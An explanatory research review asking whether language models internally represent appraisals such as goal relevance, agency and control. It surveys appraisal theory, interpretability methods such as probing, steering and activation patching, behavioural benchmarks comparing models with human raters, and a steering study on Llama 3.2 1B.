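# Do Language Models Internally Represent Appraisals Such as Goal Relevance and Blame?

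## Appraisal theory and how to look for appraisals inside a model

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories according to which emotions arise from judgments about a situation, called appraisals. These include whether the situation matters to a person's goals, whether it helps or harms them, who caused it, and whether anyone can change it. Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered the approach in the 1960s, and in the 1980s several psychologists developed rival versions precise enough to test.

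Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often identify what a person in a story feels. They learned from text rather than from programmed appraisal rules, so how they arrive at the answer is an open question. A model might work out who caused an event and infer "anger" from that, roughly as appraisal theory supposes people do. Or it might only have learned that certain words go with certain emotions. Researchers have begun to examine models' internal activity to distinguish these two explanations. To do this, they need a clear definition of an appraisal and a way to find one among the thousands of numbers that make up that activity.

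### One event, several emotions

Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for someone's well-being. Well-being includes needs, values, attachments, current goals and anything else the person cares about. Their example involves four kinds of appraisal. A woman is losing sleep, which goes against her goals (goal congruence). She sees her neighbour as the cause (agency), and she does not know (certainty) whether she can do anything about it (control).

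On this view, an event can lead to almost any emotion depending on how a person appraises it, and people who make the same appraisals should feel the same emotion. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, go as far as calling this link from appraisal to emotion a psychobiological law, which holds whatever the person's actual circumstances. Emotional differences between people and cultures would then come from differences in appraisal. Moors and colleagues cite research in which Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others and get angry.

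Appraisal dimensions are the scales on which people judge situations. Theorists disagree about the full list, but the table gives the main ones, applied to a student who has failed an exam.

| Dimension | What the person judges | The failed exam | Related terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | Does this touch anything I care about? | She needs the grade for medical school | Motivational relevance, importance |
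| Goal congruence | Does it help or hinder my goals? | It hinders them | Goal conduciveness, motive consistency |
| Pleasantness | Is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself? | Seeing the grade is unpleasant | Intrinsic valence |
| Agency | Who or what caused it? | She did, or her teacher, or a fever | Cause, accountability |
| Controllability | Can I change or prevent it? | She can resit in June | Coping potential, power |
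| Certainty | How sure am I of what is happening and what comes next? | The grade is final, her university place is in doubt | Predictability |
| Fit with norms | Does it break a rule or standard, mine or other people's? | Someone cheated, or marked unfairly | Norm compatibility, legitimacy |

Most versions of the theory include goal relevance, goal congruence, agency, controllability and certainty. Theorists disagree about pleasantness. Klaus Scherer includes it, as do Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth in their joint work, but Lazarus leaves it out. Smith and Lazarus argue that pleasantness is a property of the emotional response, so it cannot be one of the judgments that produce the response. This matters when someone looks for these dimensions in a model. A root canal is unpleasant but serves the patient's goals, so a signal that tracked only pleasantness would wrongly class it as goal-incongruent.

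Theorists also disagree about where norms belong. Scherer gives them a separate step, while Lazarus treats them as part of goal congruence. In Scherer's component process model, which *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* describes, a person checks an event in a fixed order: its relevance, its implications, their ability to cope, and finally what it means for their self-image and for their social norms and values.

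The student's emotion depends on what caused her to fail the exam. If she never opened the textbook, she feels guilty. If the teacher set questions on a chapter the class had not covered, she is angry. If she woke up with a fever that morning, nobody is at fault and she is sad. Only agency differs between the three cases, since the grade and the damage to her plans are the same.

The evidence for this pattern is good for guilt and anger and weaker for sadness. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one appraisal, such as a time when they felt responsible for what was happening. The students then rated what they had felt on scales from 1 to 9. Guilt averaged 5.00 when they themselves had been responsible or in control and 2.97 when someone else had been. Anger averaged 5.80 when someone else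 had been and 4.51 when they themselves had been. Sadness averaged 6.91 when circumstances beyond anyone's control had determined what happened, against 5.50 for events that people had brought about or controlled. But the difference in sadness was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the other appraisals. The events beyond anyone's control were also less pleasant, involved bigger obstacles and tended to matter more, which may explain why the students felt sad.

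The failed exam is a fair illustration of the theory, but students' emotions around real exams have fit it less neatly. Ellsworth and Smith recount an earlier study in which they followed students as they waited for a midterm and then got their grades. Guilt did not reliably go with self-agency, possibly because of the setting, and no student reported feeling particularly sad.

Agency also covers both responsibility and control, which are logically separate. Someone who forgets to set the brakes on a San Francisco hill is responsible for what follows but has no control over it. The students who recalled being responsible reported more guilt (5.82) than those who recalled being in control (4.17). Yet when the same students rated responsibility and control on separate scales, the ratings correlated so closely that the researchers merged them into one dimension. Smith and Lazarus point out that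 a person can cause harm without being blamed for it, typically because they could not have done otherwise. Theories of blame explain in much more detail what blame requires beyond causing harm.

### Whether appraisals cause emotions

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether an appraisal causes an emotion or is part of it. Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, argued that it is both. He called appraisal a necessary and sufficient cause of emotion, and admitted that this was the strongest and most controversial position he could take. He compared appraisal to the microbe in an infectious disease, which causes the illness and is present throughout it. When the microbe goes, the patient is no longer sick. In the same way, a person's anger includes the thought that someone has wronged them, and fades when they stop thinking so.

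Few other theorists go that far. According to Moors and colleagues, most appraisal theorists think that appraisal triggers emotions and makes them differ from one another, but accept that other processes sometimes do so too. They also accept that bodily changes and behaviour influence appraisal. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990) note that several researchers, including Smith and Ellsworth, had linked patterns of appraisal to emotions without necessarily claiming that one produces the other. Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that appraisals have any causal power and thinks they describe an emotional experience.

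Researchers can't change one appraisal in a person while leaving everything else alone. They mostly ask people what they remember thinking and feeling, so both answers come from the same memory. They can intervene directly on a language model, although that doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, altered appraisal signals inside a model and changed the emotions it named. They acknowledge that appraisals in the model may still only be correlated with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

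### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Suppose we give a model two prompts. One says "I failed the exam because I never opened the textbook", the other says "I failed the exam because the teacher tested us on the wrong chapter", and each ends by asking for the writer's emotion. The model answers "guilt" to the first and "anger" to the second. The methods below are different ways to find out what inside the model causes the different answers.

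A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. Llama 3.2 1B, the small open model on which Tak and colleagues did their most detailed work, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. Each layer adds to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

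The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, such as "teacher" or "textbook". The feed-forward part further processes the token's own state. Because the hidden state is a running total, researchers also call it the residual stream. They often study it at the last token of the prompt, since the model predicts its answer from the state at that token.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states. To find agency, a researcher collects many descriptions of events along with people's ratings of how far someone else caused them, runs the descriptions through the model, and fits the formula

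predicted rating = v · x + b

where x is the hidden state, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If the probe works, it should give the teacher prompt a high score and the textbook prompt a low one. The weights v then serve as a direction for other-agency, a line through the space of hidden states along which the model's activity shifts as other people become more responsible. A simple probe of this kind can miss information that is present in a more tangled form. When Tak and colleagues replaced their linear emotion probe with a small neural network, accuracy in the early layers went up considerably.

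Steering adds a multiple of such a direction to the model's hidden state while the model runs, x → x + βv/‖v‖. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ means that β alone sets the size of the change. With a positive β on the textbook prompt, the model should behave more as though somebody else had caused the failure, and its answer should shift from guilt towards anger. A negative β on the teacher prompt should do the reverse.

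Activation patching does not require finding a direction. The researcher runs the model on the teacher prompt, saves its activity at one place, and copies that activity into the same place during a run on the textbook prompt. If the answer changes to "anger", the copied activity contained whatever caused the change. But it also contained everything else that distinguishes the two sentences, so patching is better for finding where a model does something than for identifying what it represents there.

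Ablation removes part of a model's computation to test whether its output depends on that part. Tak and colleagues replaced a component's output with zeros, or with random numbers scaled to the same overall size, and checked whether the model still named the same emotion. A researcher can also remove a single direction from the hidden state and leave the rest intact. If the model can no longer distinguish guilt from anger in the two exam prompts after the agency direction is removed, it was relying on that direction.

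All of these methods, except perhaps patching, require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. People then read the texts on which a feature is active and work out what it represents. One feature might be active whenever somebody blames a teacher, a boss or a referee, for example. Features can also be used to steer a model. Templeton and colleagues (2024) controlled a model's outputs, including its stated goals and biases, by fixing the strength of chosen features.

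### Three tests for a represented appraisal

None of these methods alone can establish whether a model represents an appraisal. It is reasonable to say that it does if a probe can detect the appraisal in new kinds of text, the signal it detects is distinct from related properties and from wording, and changing that signal changes the model's answers.

The reading test is the easiest to pass, and people often make it too easy. A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples, so researchers score it on examples they held back. That is necessary, but the held-back examples usually come from the same dataset and share its style and kinds of events. A better check is to train the probe on short first-person accounts of exams and quarrels, then test it on news reports or dialogue. The probe should still work on the new texts if it has learned agency, but not if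 it has only learned that "my teacher" tends to come before anger.

Distinctness is harder to establish because appraisals often occur together. In Ellsworth and Smith's study, ratings of unfairness correlated with ratings of agency about as strongly (0.40 on average) as the agency ratings correlated with one another (0.41). When something bad had happened, the ratings barely separated "someone else did it" from "it was unfair." A probe trained on human ratings like these will probably learn a mixture of the two, and researchers may then label it "agency" when part of it is unfairness or general unpleasantness.

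There is a mathematical remedy for part of this. Before steering, Tak and colleagues took each appraisal direction and subtracted whatever a combination of the other appraisal directions could reproduce:

z = v − Pv

Here Pv is the part of v that the other directions can reproduce, computed by projecting v onto the space they span. The researchers then steered with the remainder, z. This guards against overlap with the other appraisals on their list, but not with properties nobody measured, most obviously wording. To control for wording, researchers have to write better texts. A story about an examiner who is strict but fair separates other-agency from unfairness. To separate agency from wording, a researcher can keep the agent and change the grammar, as in "The teacher failed me" and "I was failed by the teacher," or swap the agent and keep nearly the same words, as in "The teacher failed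 me" and "I failed the teacher."

The intervention test shows whether the model uses the signal. A hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect anything downstream. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, Tak and colleagues found that appraisals were strongly readable towards the final layers, but steering on appraisals in the later layers had no effect. Someone who had only run probes might have chosen the wrong layers for an intervention.

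The model's answer should change in the specific way the theory predicts, since a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model. Increasing other-agency in a bad situation should produce anger in particular, and a random push of the same size should not. The intervention should also leave unrelated abilities intact. Tak and colleagues ran a control of this sort for their patching results and found that the components that mattered for naming emotions were not critical for a different task with similar syntax.

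A signal that passes all of these tests would show that the model has a usable concept of, say, who caused an event. But it might not play the role Lazarus gave to appraisal, which is to come before the emotion and produce it. Establishing the order of events inside the model is a separate task, and usually a harder one.

### A character's situation and the model's own

When the model answers "guilt" to an exam prompt, the answer is a judgment about what failing the exam means for the prompt's writer, not for the model. A reader makes the same kind of judgment about a character in a novel.

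Film researchers make a similar distinction. In *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion*, Dab, Zall and Kangavari (2026) separate perceived emotions, which a video conveys, from induced emotions, which the viewer feels. For example, a viewer can see that a character is terrified but feel bored.

In the original theory, a reader's judgment about a character might not count as an appraisal. Lazarus distinguishes knowledge, which is what a person believes about how things work and what is going on, from appraisal, which is the evaluation of that knowledge for one's own well-being. Knowledge can be held without emotion, and there is no emotion without a personal stake. By that standard, a model that works out that a student blames her teacher has knowledge about the student's appraisal. Research on language models tends to use "appraisal" more loosely,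 for any judgment of what a situation means for someone. The looser use is harmless as long as nobody concludes that a model makes appraisals in Lazarus's sense because it can recognise guilt.

For comparison, researchers can easily build a system whose appraisals concern its own situation. Prasad (2027), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote appraisal formulas into an agent that learns from rewards to move around a grid. The formulas use the agent's own position, goal and view, so there is no doubt whose situation the appraisals describe. Goal relevance rises as the agent gets closer to its goal, and coping potential is one minus the share of all threats that are in its view. When Prasad penalised low coping potential heavily enough, the agent stopped going for a valuable goal behind a corridor lined with lava. An ordinary agent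 chose that goal 73% of the time. Prasad then shuffled the appraisal values, so that the penalties were just as large and frequent but no longer matched the agent's actual position, and the avoidance almost disappeared.

Nobody specified whose situation a signal in a language model is about, so researchers have to find out. The natural way is to keep the type of event fixed and change who it happens to. For example, a student in a story fails an exam, the user reports failing one, or the model itself keeps failing to get a piece of software to pass its tests. A direction in the model's activations that responds only to the story and the user concerns other people. If it also responds to the failing tests, the model may be tracking its own success and failure, or it may be treating the assistant it plays as one more character. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with a probe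 alone.

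## What models answer when asked to appraise a situation

The simplest way to find out how a model appraises a situation is to ask it. A researcher shows the model a story, asks how much control the main character had or whose fault it was, and compares the answer with people's answers. This gives researchers an idea of which appraisals to look for inside the model, but it can't show what happens there.

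In studies from 2023, models' appraisals only partly matched people's. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) gave three OpenAI models a clinical questionnaire about stressful events that unfold in stages, such as a friend moving away or colleagues complaining about your work. The models' answers often changed from stage to stage as people's do. But GPT-4 rated quarrels and losses as equally controllable, whereas people feel more in control of a quarrel. *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) compared ChatGPT with annotators who rated 241 Reddit posts about COVID-19 on 24 appraisal dimensions and explained each rating. ChatGPT's ratings correlated only modestly with the annotators' (0.388). Crowd workers judged its explanations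 to be as good as the annotators', but they saw only explanations for ratings within one point of an annotator's.

### Models answer like readers

A woman who failed an exam can rate how much it mattered to her, and a stranger can read her account and guess her rating. The two ratings often differ, and models' answers are closer to the stranger's.

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) used 1,200 short descriptions that people had written of events in their own lives. The writers had rated their events on 21 appraisal dimensions, and five readers had rated them from the text alone. On 20 of the 21 dimensions, GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the average reader's than with the writer's. For goal relevance, agreement was 0.665 with the average reader and 0.427 with the writer, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement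 and 0 is chance agreement.

Part of this gap is statistical, because an average of five ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to agree with. The rest probably comes from missing information, since a short description rarely shows how much a grade meant to its author. Human readers had trouble judging this too. The average reader's agreement with the author on goal relevance was 0.474, only a little better than GPT-4's. A probe that predicts authors' ratings may therefore fail because the text doesn't contain the answer, even if the model represents all the information the text does contain.

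### Swapping one person's reasons for another's

For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the disagreement between narrators and readers. They asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event, and a chatbot assembled each person's answers into a story of about 95 words. The narrators then explained in their own words how much the event had mattered, whether things had gone as expected, how it had helped or hurt them, whether they had felt in control, and who or what was most responsible. Next they rated 22 statements, such as "This situation is under my control", on a five-point scale, rated how positive and how negative they had felt, and picked any number of emotions from a list. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read only the story and answered the same questions as if they were the narrator.

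The strangers sometimes judged a situation quite differently from the narrator. One narrator, whose friend's 96-year-old mother had died, wrote that the situation hadn't really helped or hurt. A stranger answering for the narrator wrote that it had hurt, because someone they knew had died.

For each statement, the researchers picked the stories on which the narrator's and a stranger's ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. They gave the model the story with the narrator's explanation, then the same story with the stranger's explanation, and asked for a rating each time. They compared two quantities:

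change in the model's rating = f(s, r₃) − f(s, r₁)

change in the human rating = a₃ − a₁

For each story, the researchers measured how much the model's rating changed when they replaced the narrator's explanation with the stranger's, and how much the stranger's own rating differed from the narrator's. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these two changes across the stories. It is close to 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, and close to 0 if swapping the explanations has no systematic effect. If the narrator rates "This is a good situation" at 4 and the stranger rates it at 2, the human change is −2. A model that goes from 4 to 3 has moved in the right direction but only half as far, and doing this consistently doesn't lower the correlation.

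The researchers used the same comparison to test whether the swap changed the model's ratings of how positive or negative the narrator felt and its choice of emotions. This half of the experiment is more informative because the explanation doesn't have to mention an emotion, whereas one that says "I had no control" practically states the control rating, and a model only has to understand the sentence.

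In all the models, the chosen emotions changed most like people's for general relevance and congruence, which fits appraisal theory. But the relevance comparison must have included few stories, because narrators and strangers nearly always agreed that the event mattered. The explanations also differ in wording, tone and more than one appraisal at a time. Sun and colleagues accept that the method "does not prove causal reasoning".

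### Good predictions without much use of appraisals

The table compares the six models with the strangers. The emotion scores measure how well the chosen emotions match the narrator's in each story, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how closely the models' appraisal ratings followed people's when the explanations changed.

| | Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | Negative emotions | Positive emotions | Response to swapped explanations |
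|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 | Moderate to strong |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 | Moderate to strong |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.430 | 0.617 | 0.513 | Moderate to strong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.450 | Weaker |
| PsyLLM | 0.349 | 0.593 | 0.441 | Weaker |
| EmoLLaMa | 0.443 | 0.532 | 0.224 | Near zero |

PsyLLM, a model with extra training on counselling dialogues, rated appraisals more accurately than any other model and identified negative emotions better than the strangers did. But its answers changed little when the explanation changed. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B, which also identified negative emotions well. Both models may rely mostly on the events themselves, having learned that people are usually sad after a bereavement and angry after a cancelled flight. That approach would work less well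 when someone interprets an event in an unusual way.

All six models did worse than the strangers on positive emotions, and their choices of positive emotions responded less to the swap. They often missed hope and gratitude. GPT-5.2 picked "hopeful" in 32% of the cases where the narrator had, compared with 60% for the strangers. But the size of the shortfall depends on the scoring. Pooling the labels from all the stories, instead of scoring each story separately, put Claude slightly ahead of the strangers, at 0.535 against 0.525.

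Sun and colleagues also had each model write its own explanations and then use them to answer the other questions. If a model works out emotions from appraisals, writing the appraisals down first shouldn't do much harm. But GPT-5.2's score on negative emotions fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055. Using the narrators' explanations instead barely changed these scores and made every model's appraisal ratings more accurate.

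One likely reason is that models exaggerate. A sports fan whose team had lost a big game wrote that he hadn't felt in control because he was just watching from home. Claude, answering for him, wrote that the game and a lost bet had left him feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". A model that reads its own exaggerated account may well pick too many emotions, or the wrong ones.

GPT-5.2 chose emotions more accurately without stated appraisals. This counts against the simplest appraisal account, in which a model uses the appraisals it states to arrive at an emotion. The model may still form better appraisals internally than the ones it writes down.

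### Goal relevance and accountability are harder than they look

Sun and colleagues report that the models were relatively good at relevance and had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty. They compare this with child development, where recent work suggests that children understand relevance and congruence before control and accountability.

The finding about relevance needs a caveat because nearly everyone agreed with the statement "This situation matters to me", having picked events worth telling. A model can do well on it by always agreeing, and even EmoLLaMa, the weakest model overall, had a smaller error than the strangers. Of all 22 statements, Claude did worst on "This situation relates to my goals and plans", the one closest to goal relevance in the strict sense, with an error of 0.500 against the strangers' 0.442. On Tak and Gratch's measure, which corrects for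 chance agreement, GPT-4 matched authors' ratings much better for their own responsibility (0.655) than for goal relevance (0.427). Models are good at telling whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant for someone, but there is much less evidence that they can tell how far it bears on the person's goals.

Smaller models had trouble with accountability in a more controlled setting. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote vignettes set on a game show, in a business deal and in a relationship. The vignettes were based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other. In 150 prompts, the researchers told a model only which of six emotions a player felt and asked it to infer what had happened and how the player appraised it.

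A player who feels regret should tend to hold themselves responsible, and one who feels anger should blame the other player. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of the player's own responsibility did not differ significantly between the six emotions (F = 1.78), and neither did its ratings of the other player's responsibility (F = 1.14). Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and OpenAI's o3-mini gave different ratings for different emotions, but did not reliably match emotions to the right party. All four models linked emotions to goal conduciveness (goal congruence) and associated joy with getting what you want.

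The researchers also ran the task in the other direction, with 432 prompts that described the outcome and the player's appraisals. In 52% to 58% of cases, the models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Their ratings of how strong each emotion would be depended heavily on the outcome and its fairness, but little on who was accountable. Gemma gave high anger ratings whenever the player found the situation unfair, even if nobody had betrayed them. The models may have learned the same blend of unfairness and agency that appeared in the students' ratings in Ellsworth and Smith's study.

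These results come from one kind of game and from models that were small even by 2025 standards, and the answers counted as correct came from theory rather than from people. Stronger models do better with real stories. In CAREBench, Claude was closer than the strangers to the narrators' ratings of their own responsibility (an error of 0.323 against 0.389) and about as close as they were on other people's responsibility. But GPT-5.2 was worse than the strangers on other people's responsibility (0.451 against 0.402).

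### Models are tidier than people

People follow the typical appraisal pattern for each emotion loosely, and models follow it much more strictly.

In an early study, Tak and Gratch gave GPT-4 a set of 200 short stories that psychologists had written to evoke 20 different emotions. Each story describes an event without saying how the character reacted. GPT-4's average appraisal ratings were close to people's on most dimensions, with a correlation of 0.945 for pleasantness. But when the researchers trained a classifier to identify the intended emotion from ten appraisal ratings, it was right 94.5% of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 45.8% with people's. Some of that gap arises because GPT-4 is effectively a single rater, while the human ratings came from many people.

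Researchers at Penn State tested eight newer models for the same tendency in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised October 2026). Their benchmark, CoRE, contains 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. People and models rated each scenario on 17 appraisal dimensions. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did, and differed more from one emotion to another. A classifier that identified the emotion from the ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people, where 1 is perfect.

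Models from different companies also agreed more with one another about an emotion's typical appraisals than groups of people did. Giving the models demographic personas didn't make the pattern more human. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the pattern was present before the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so it probably comes from the text models learn from.

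Earlier versions of the paper came to almost the opposite conclusion. They introduced CoRE with 274 scenarios and compared the models with published findings about people. Emotions were hard to identify from some models' ratings (the score for disgust was as low as 0.16 with Llama 3), and the researchers called the models' emotional reasoning fragile and uneven. For the revision, they collected ratings of the same scenarios from 41 people, and emotions were even harder to identify from these than from the models' ratings. The earlier versions took clearly separated emotions as a sign of good emotional reasoning, but people don't separate them clearly either. The revised version also tested a different set of models, without Llama 3, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

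The difference between models and people is probably real but smaller than the gap between 0.26 and 0.63 suggests. On average, fewer than four people rated each scenario, and they were different people each time. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.44, so more than half of the variation between scenarios came from who did the rating or from noise. The researchers point out that the disagreement isn't just noise, because individual raters departed from the consensus in consistent ways. But these differences still spread out the points for an emotion when different people rate different scenarios.

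The prompt also named the emotion, ending with something like "and you felt guilty", so a model could rate the scenario largely from its knowledge of what guilt usually involves. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also separated emotions sharply in stories that didn't name an emotion.

If a model rates nearly every angry scenario as unfair and caused by someone else, a probe trained on the model's own agency ratings can succeed by detecting anger rather than agency, unless the scenarios include people who are angry at themselves.

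### A stated appraisal may not be a used one

Suppose a model correctly says that the teacher caused the failed exam, and also says that the student is angry. It may have used the appraisal to choose the emotion. It may instead have recognised a typical angry story and then supplied the appraisals that go with anger, or inferred each answer from the text separately. Its answers would look the same in all three cases.

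Sun and colleagues' swap comes closest to testing whether a model uses an appraisal, because it changes the explanation and keeps the story the same. Claude's answers change with the explanation, but the explanation states an appraisal in words. The result therefore shows that Claude can use an appraisal it is given, not that it forms one when it reads the story alone.

These studies also don't test whether a model appraises its own situation, because none of the prompts concerns something that happens to the model. Many address the model as "you", but they have it imagine being the narrator or picture an event in a human life.

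Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states might distinguish an angry player who blames the other player from a regretful one who blames herself, even though its responsibility ratings do not.

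## Pleasantness and agency in small open models

In July 2025, Tak and colleagues published what seems to be the first study to look for appraisals in a language model's hidden states and then change them. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller relative of the Llama model that Yeo and Jaidka asked for responsibility ratings, which hardly varied with a player's emotion. Tak and colleagues found directions for pleasantness and for other people's agency. Pushing the hidden state along these directions changed the emotions the model named, mostly as appraisal theory predicts. But the pushes worked in only a few layers, and they may have changed the emotion directly rather than through an appraisal.

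### The events and the models

The texts come from crowd-enVENT, a collection that Enrica Troiano, Laura Oberländer and Roman Klinger published in 2023. They asked crowd workers to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, then rate their appraisals of it from 1 to 5. One writer had baked a strawberry cobbler, felt proud, and gave the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency. Another, who wrote that a housemate "came at me with a knife", felt fear and gave the opposite ratings. The collection has 13 emotion labels, including "no emotion". Tak and Gratch's 1,200 descriptions also come from crowd-enVENT.

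Tak and colleagues say the dataset has 6,800 descriptions and 23 appraisals, but both figures are probably mistakes. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) and *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025) both give 6,600 and 21. Tak and colleagues' own appendix also lists 21 appraisals, and their table of one model's answers adds up to 6,600.

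Each prompt contained a request to name the emotion in a description and ended where the answer should go. Two solved examples came first: the birth of a child, labelled joy, and the death of a dog, labelled sadness. When Llama 3.2 1B could answer with any word, it often produced words that were not among the 13 labels, such as "frustration" or "happiness". The researchers therefore compared only the model's scores for those labels and took the label with the highest score as its answer.

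The ten models tested are two each from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Phi 3 and Mistral families. They have between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and between 16 and 42 layers. Each model matched the writer's label at least about 40% of the time. Human readers match it about 50% of the time on these texts, and guessing would match it about 7% of the time.

The researchers then dropped every description on which the model and the writer disagreed, to study cases where the model could do the task. For Llama 3.2 1B, that left 2,740 of the 6,600 descriptions. These included 459 of the 550 anger descriptions and 406 of the 550 about fear, but only 162 of 550 for sadness, 23 of 550 for trust and 6 of 275 for shame. The model had answered "anger" for 283 of the disgust descriptions and 188 of the sadness descriptions.

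### Where the model settles on an emotion

Before studying appraisals, Tak and colleagues looked for the layers where the models form their answer. They trained separate linear classifiers on each layer's attention output, feed-forward output and hidden state at the last token to predict the emotion label. In all ten models, accuracy on held-out descriptions rose until about the middle layers and then levelled off. In Llama 3.2 1B, it peaked at layer 10 of 16.

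Because of the filtering, the writer's label and the model's answer are the same word in every example. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it is detecting what the writer felt or the word the model is about to produce. The last layers have to contain that word, so high accuracy there is expected. The more interesting result is that accuracy stops improving six layers before the end.

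Patching gave a more exact location. The researchers ran each model on two descriptions with different emotions and copied the last token's activity from one run into the other, over a window of five neighbouring layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying whole hidden states had no effect in the early layers but usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 onwards. Copying only the attention outputs worked around layers 9 to 11 and hardly anywhere else. Copying feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. The other models showed a similar peak in their middle layers, although the transfer was less successful in the larger ones unless the window was wide.

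Ablation results supported the same location. Replacing the attention output at layer 10 with zeros or random numbers made the model get many answers wrong that it had previously gotten right. Beyond that layer, removing a whole layer's attention output at every token changed very little. In the early layers, the last token drew mostly on punctuation and parts of the prompt's format, such as "Answer" and "Context". Layer 9 was the first in which emotionally important words from the description stood out.

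Attention in these layers probably gathers the emotional content of the description at the last token, where the feed-forward parts process it further. A control task with similar syntax asked for the first word of each description, and there the final layers mattered most. The pattern held across four prompt wordings and with one to twelve solved examples.

None of these results involves appraisals. A model that went straight from "spider" to "fear" would produce them all.

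### Six appraisals, without goal relevance

Tak and colleagues fitted a separate regression probe for each appraisal dimension at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They scored each probe with R², the share of the variation in writers' ratings that it accounts for on held-out descriptions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average rating scores 0.

The reported scores cover six appraisals: pleasantness, unpleasantness, self-agency, other-agency, suddenness and predictability. They appear as curves, without values in the text. All six appraisals are hard to read in the early layers and much easier from the middle onwards, with no significant improvement after layer 10. The appraisals therefore become readable at about the same depth as the emotion, so these results don't help to decide which comes first.

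The two agency scores appear to correspond to the collection's ratings of the writer's own responsibility and other people's responsibility. The writers also rated goal relevance, control and norms, but there are no scores for these. The collection has separate ratings for the writer's own control, other people's control and control by circumstances. According to *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025), its item on norms concerns whether the actions behind the event "violated laws or socially accepted norms".

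Tak and colleagues sensibly started with dimensions that earlier research had tied closely to emotions. But most versions of appraisal theory include goal relevance and control, and these experiments don't show whether the model represents either. The pleasantness score can't substitute for a measure of goal congruence, as the root canal example shows. Even if goal relevance had been tested, low scores would have been hard to interpret, because human readers can't reliably guess those ratings from the text.

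### Isolating one appraisal from the others

Tak and colleagues separated overlapping appraisals by steering with z = v − Pv, the part of an appraisal's direction v that the other appraisals' directions can't reproduce. The formula follows from requiring that steering change one probe's output without changing the others.

Adding a vector z to a hidden state changes a probe's reading by v · z, so z has to satisfy vⱼ · z = 0 for every appraisal j that should stay fixed. To find such a vector, put the directions of the other appraisals side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Some combination of these columns, Vc, comes as close as possible to v, the direction of interest. At that point the remainder v − Vc is at right angles to every column:

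Vᵀ(v − Vc) = 0, so c = (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀv

Subtracting this combination from v gives the isolated direction:

z = v − Vc = (I − P)v, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Of all the directions that leave the other readings unchanged, z raises the reading of interest the most for a push of a given length.

The real directions have 2,048 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let pleasantness be (1, 0) and other-agency be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Adding the plain pleasantness direction would raise the pleasantness reading by 1 and the other-agency reading by 0.6. The part of pleasantness that other-agency can reproduce is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), which leaves

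z = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

Adding z changes the other-agency reading by 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0 and raises the pleasantness reading by 0.64. Since z has length 0.8, scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6), which raises pleasantness by 0.8. The isolated push therefore raises pleasantness by a fifth less than a plain push of the same length, and this difference grows as the two directions overlap more.

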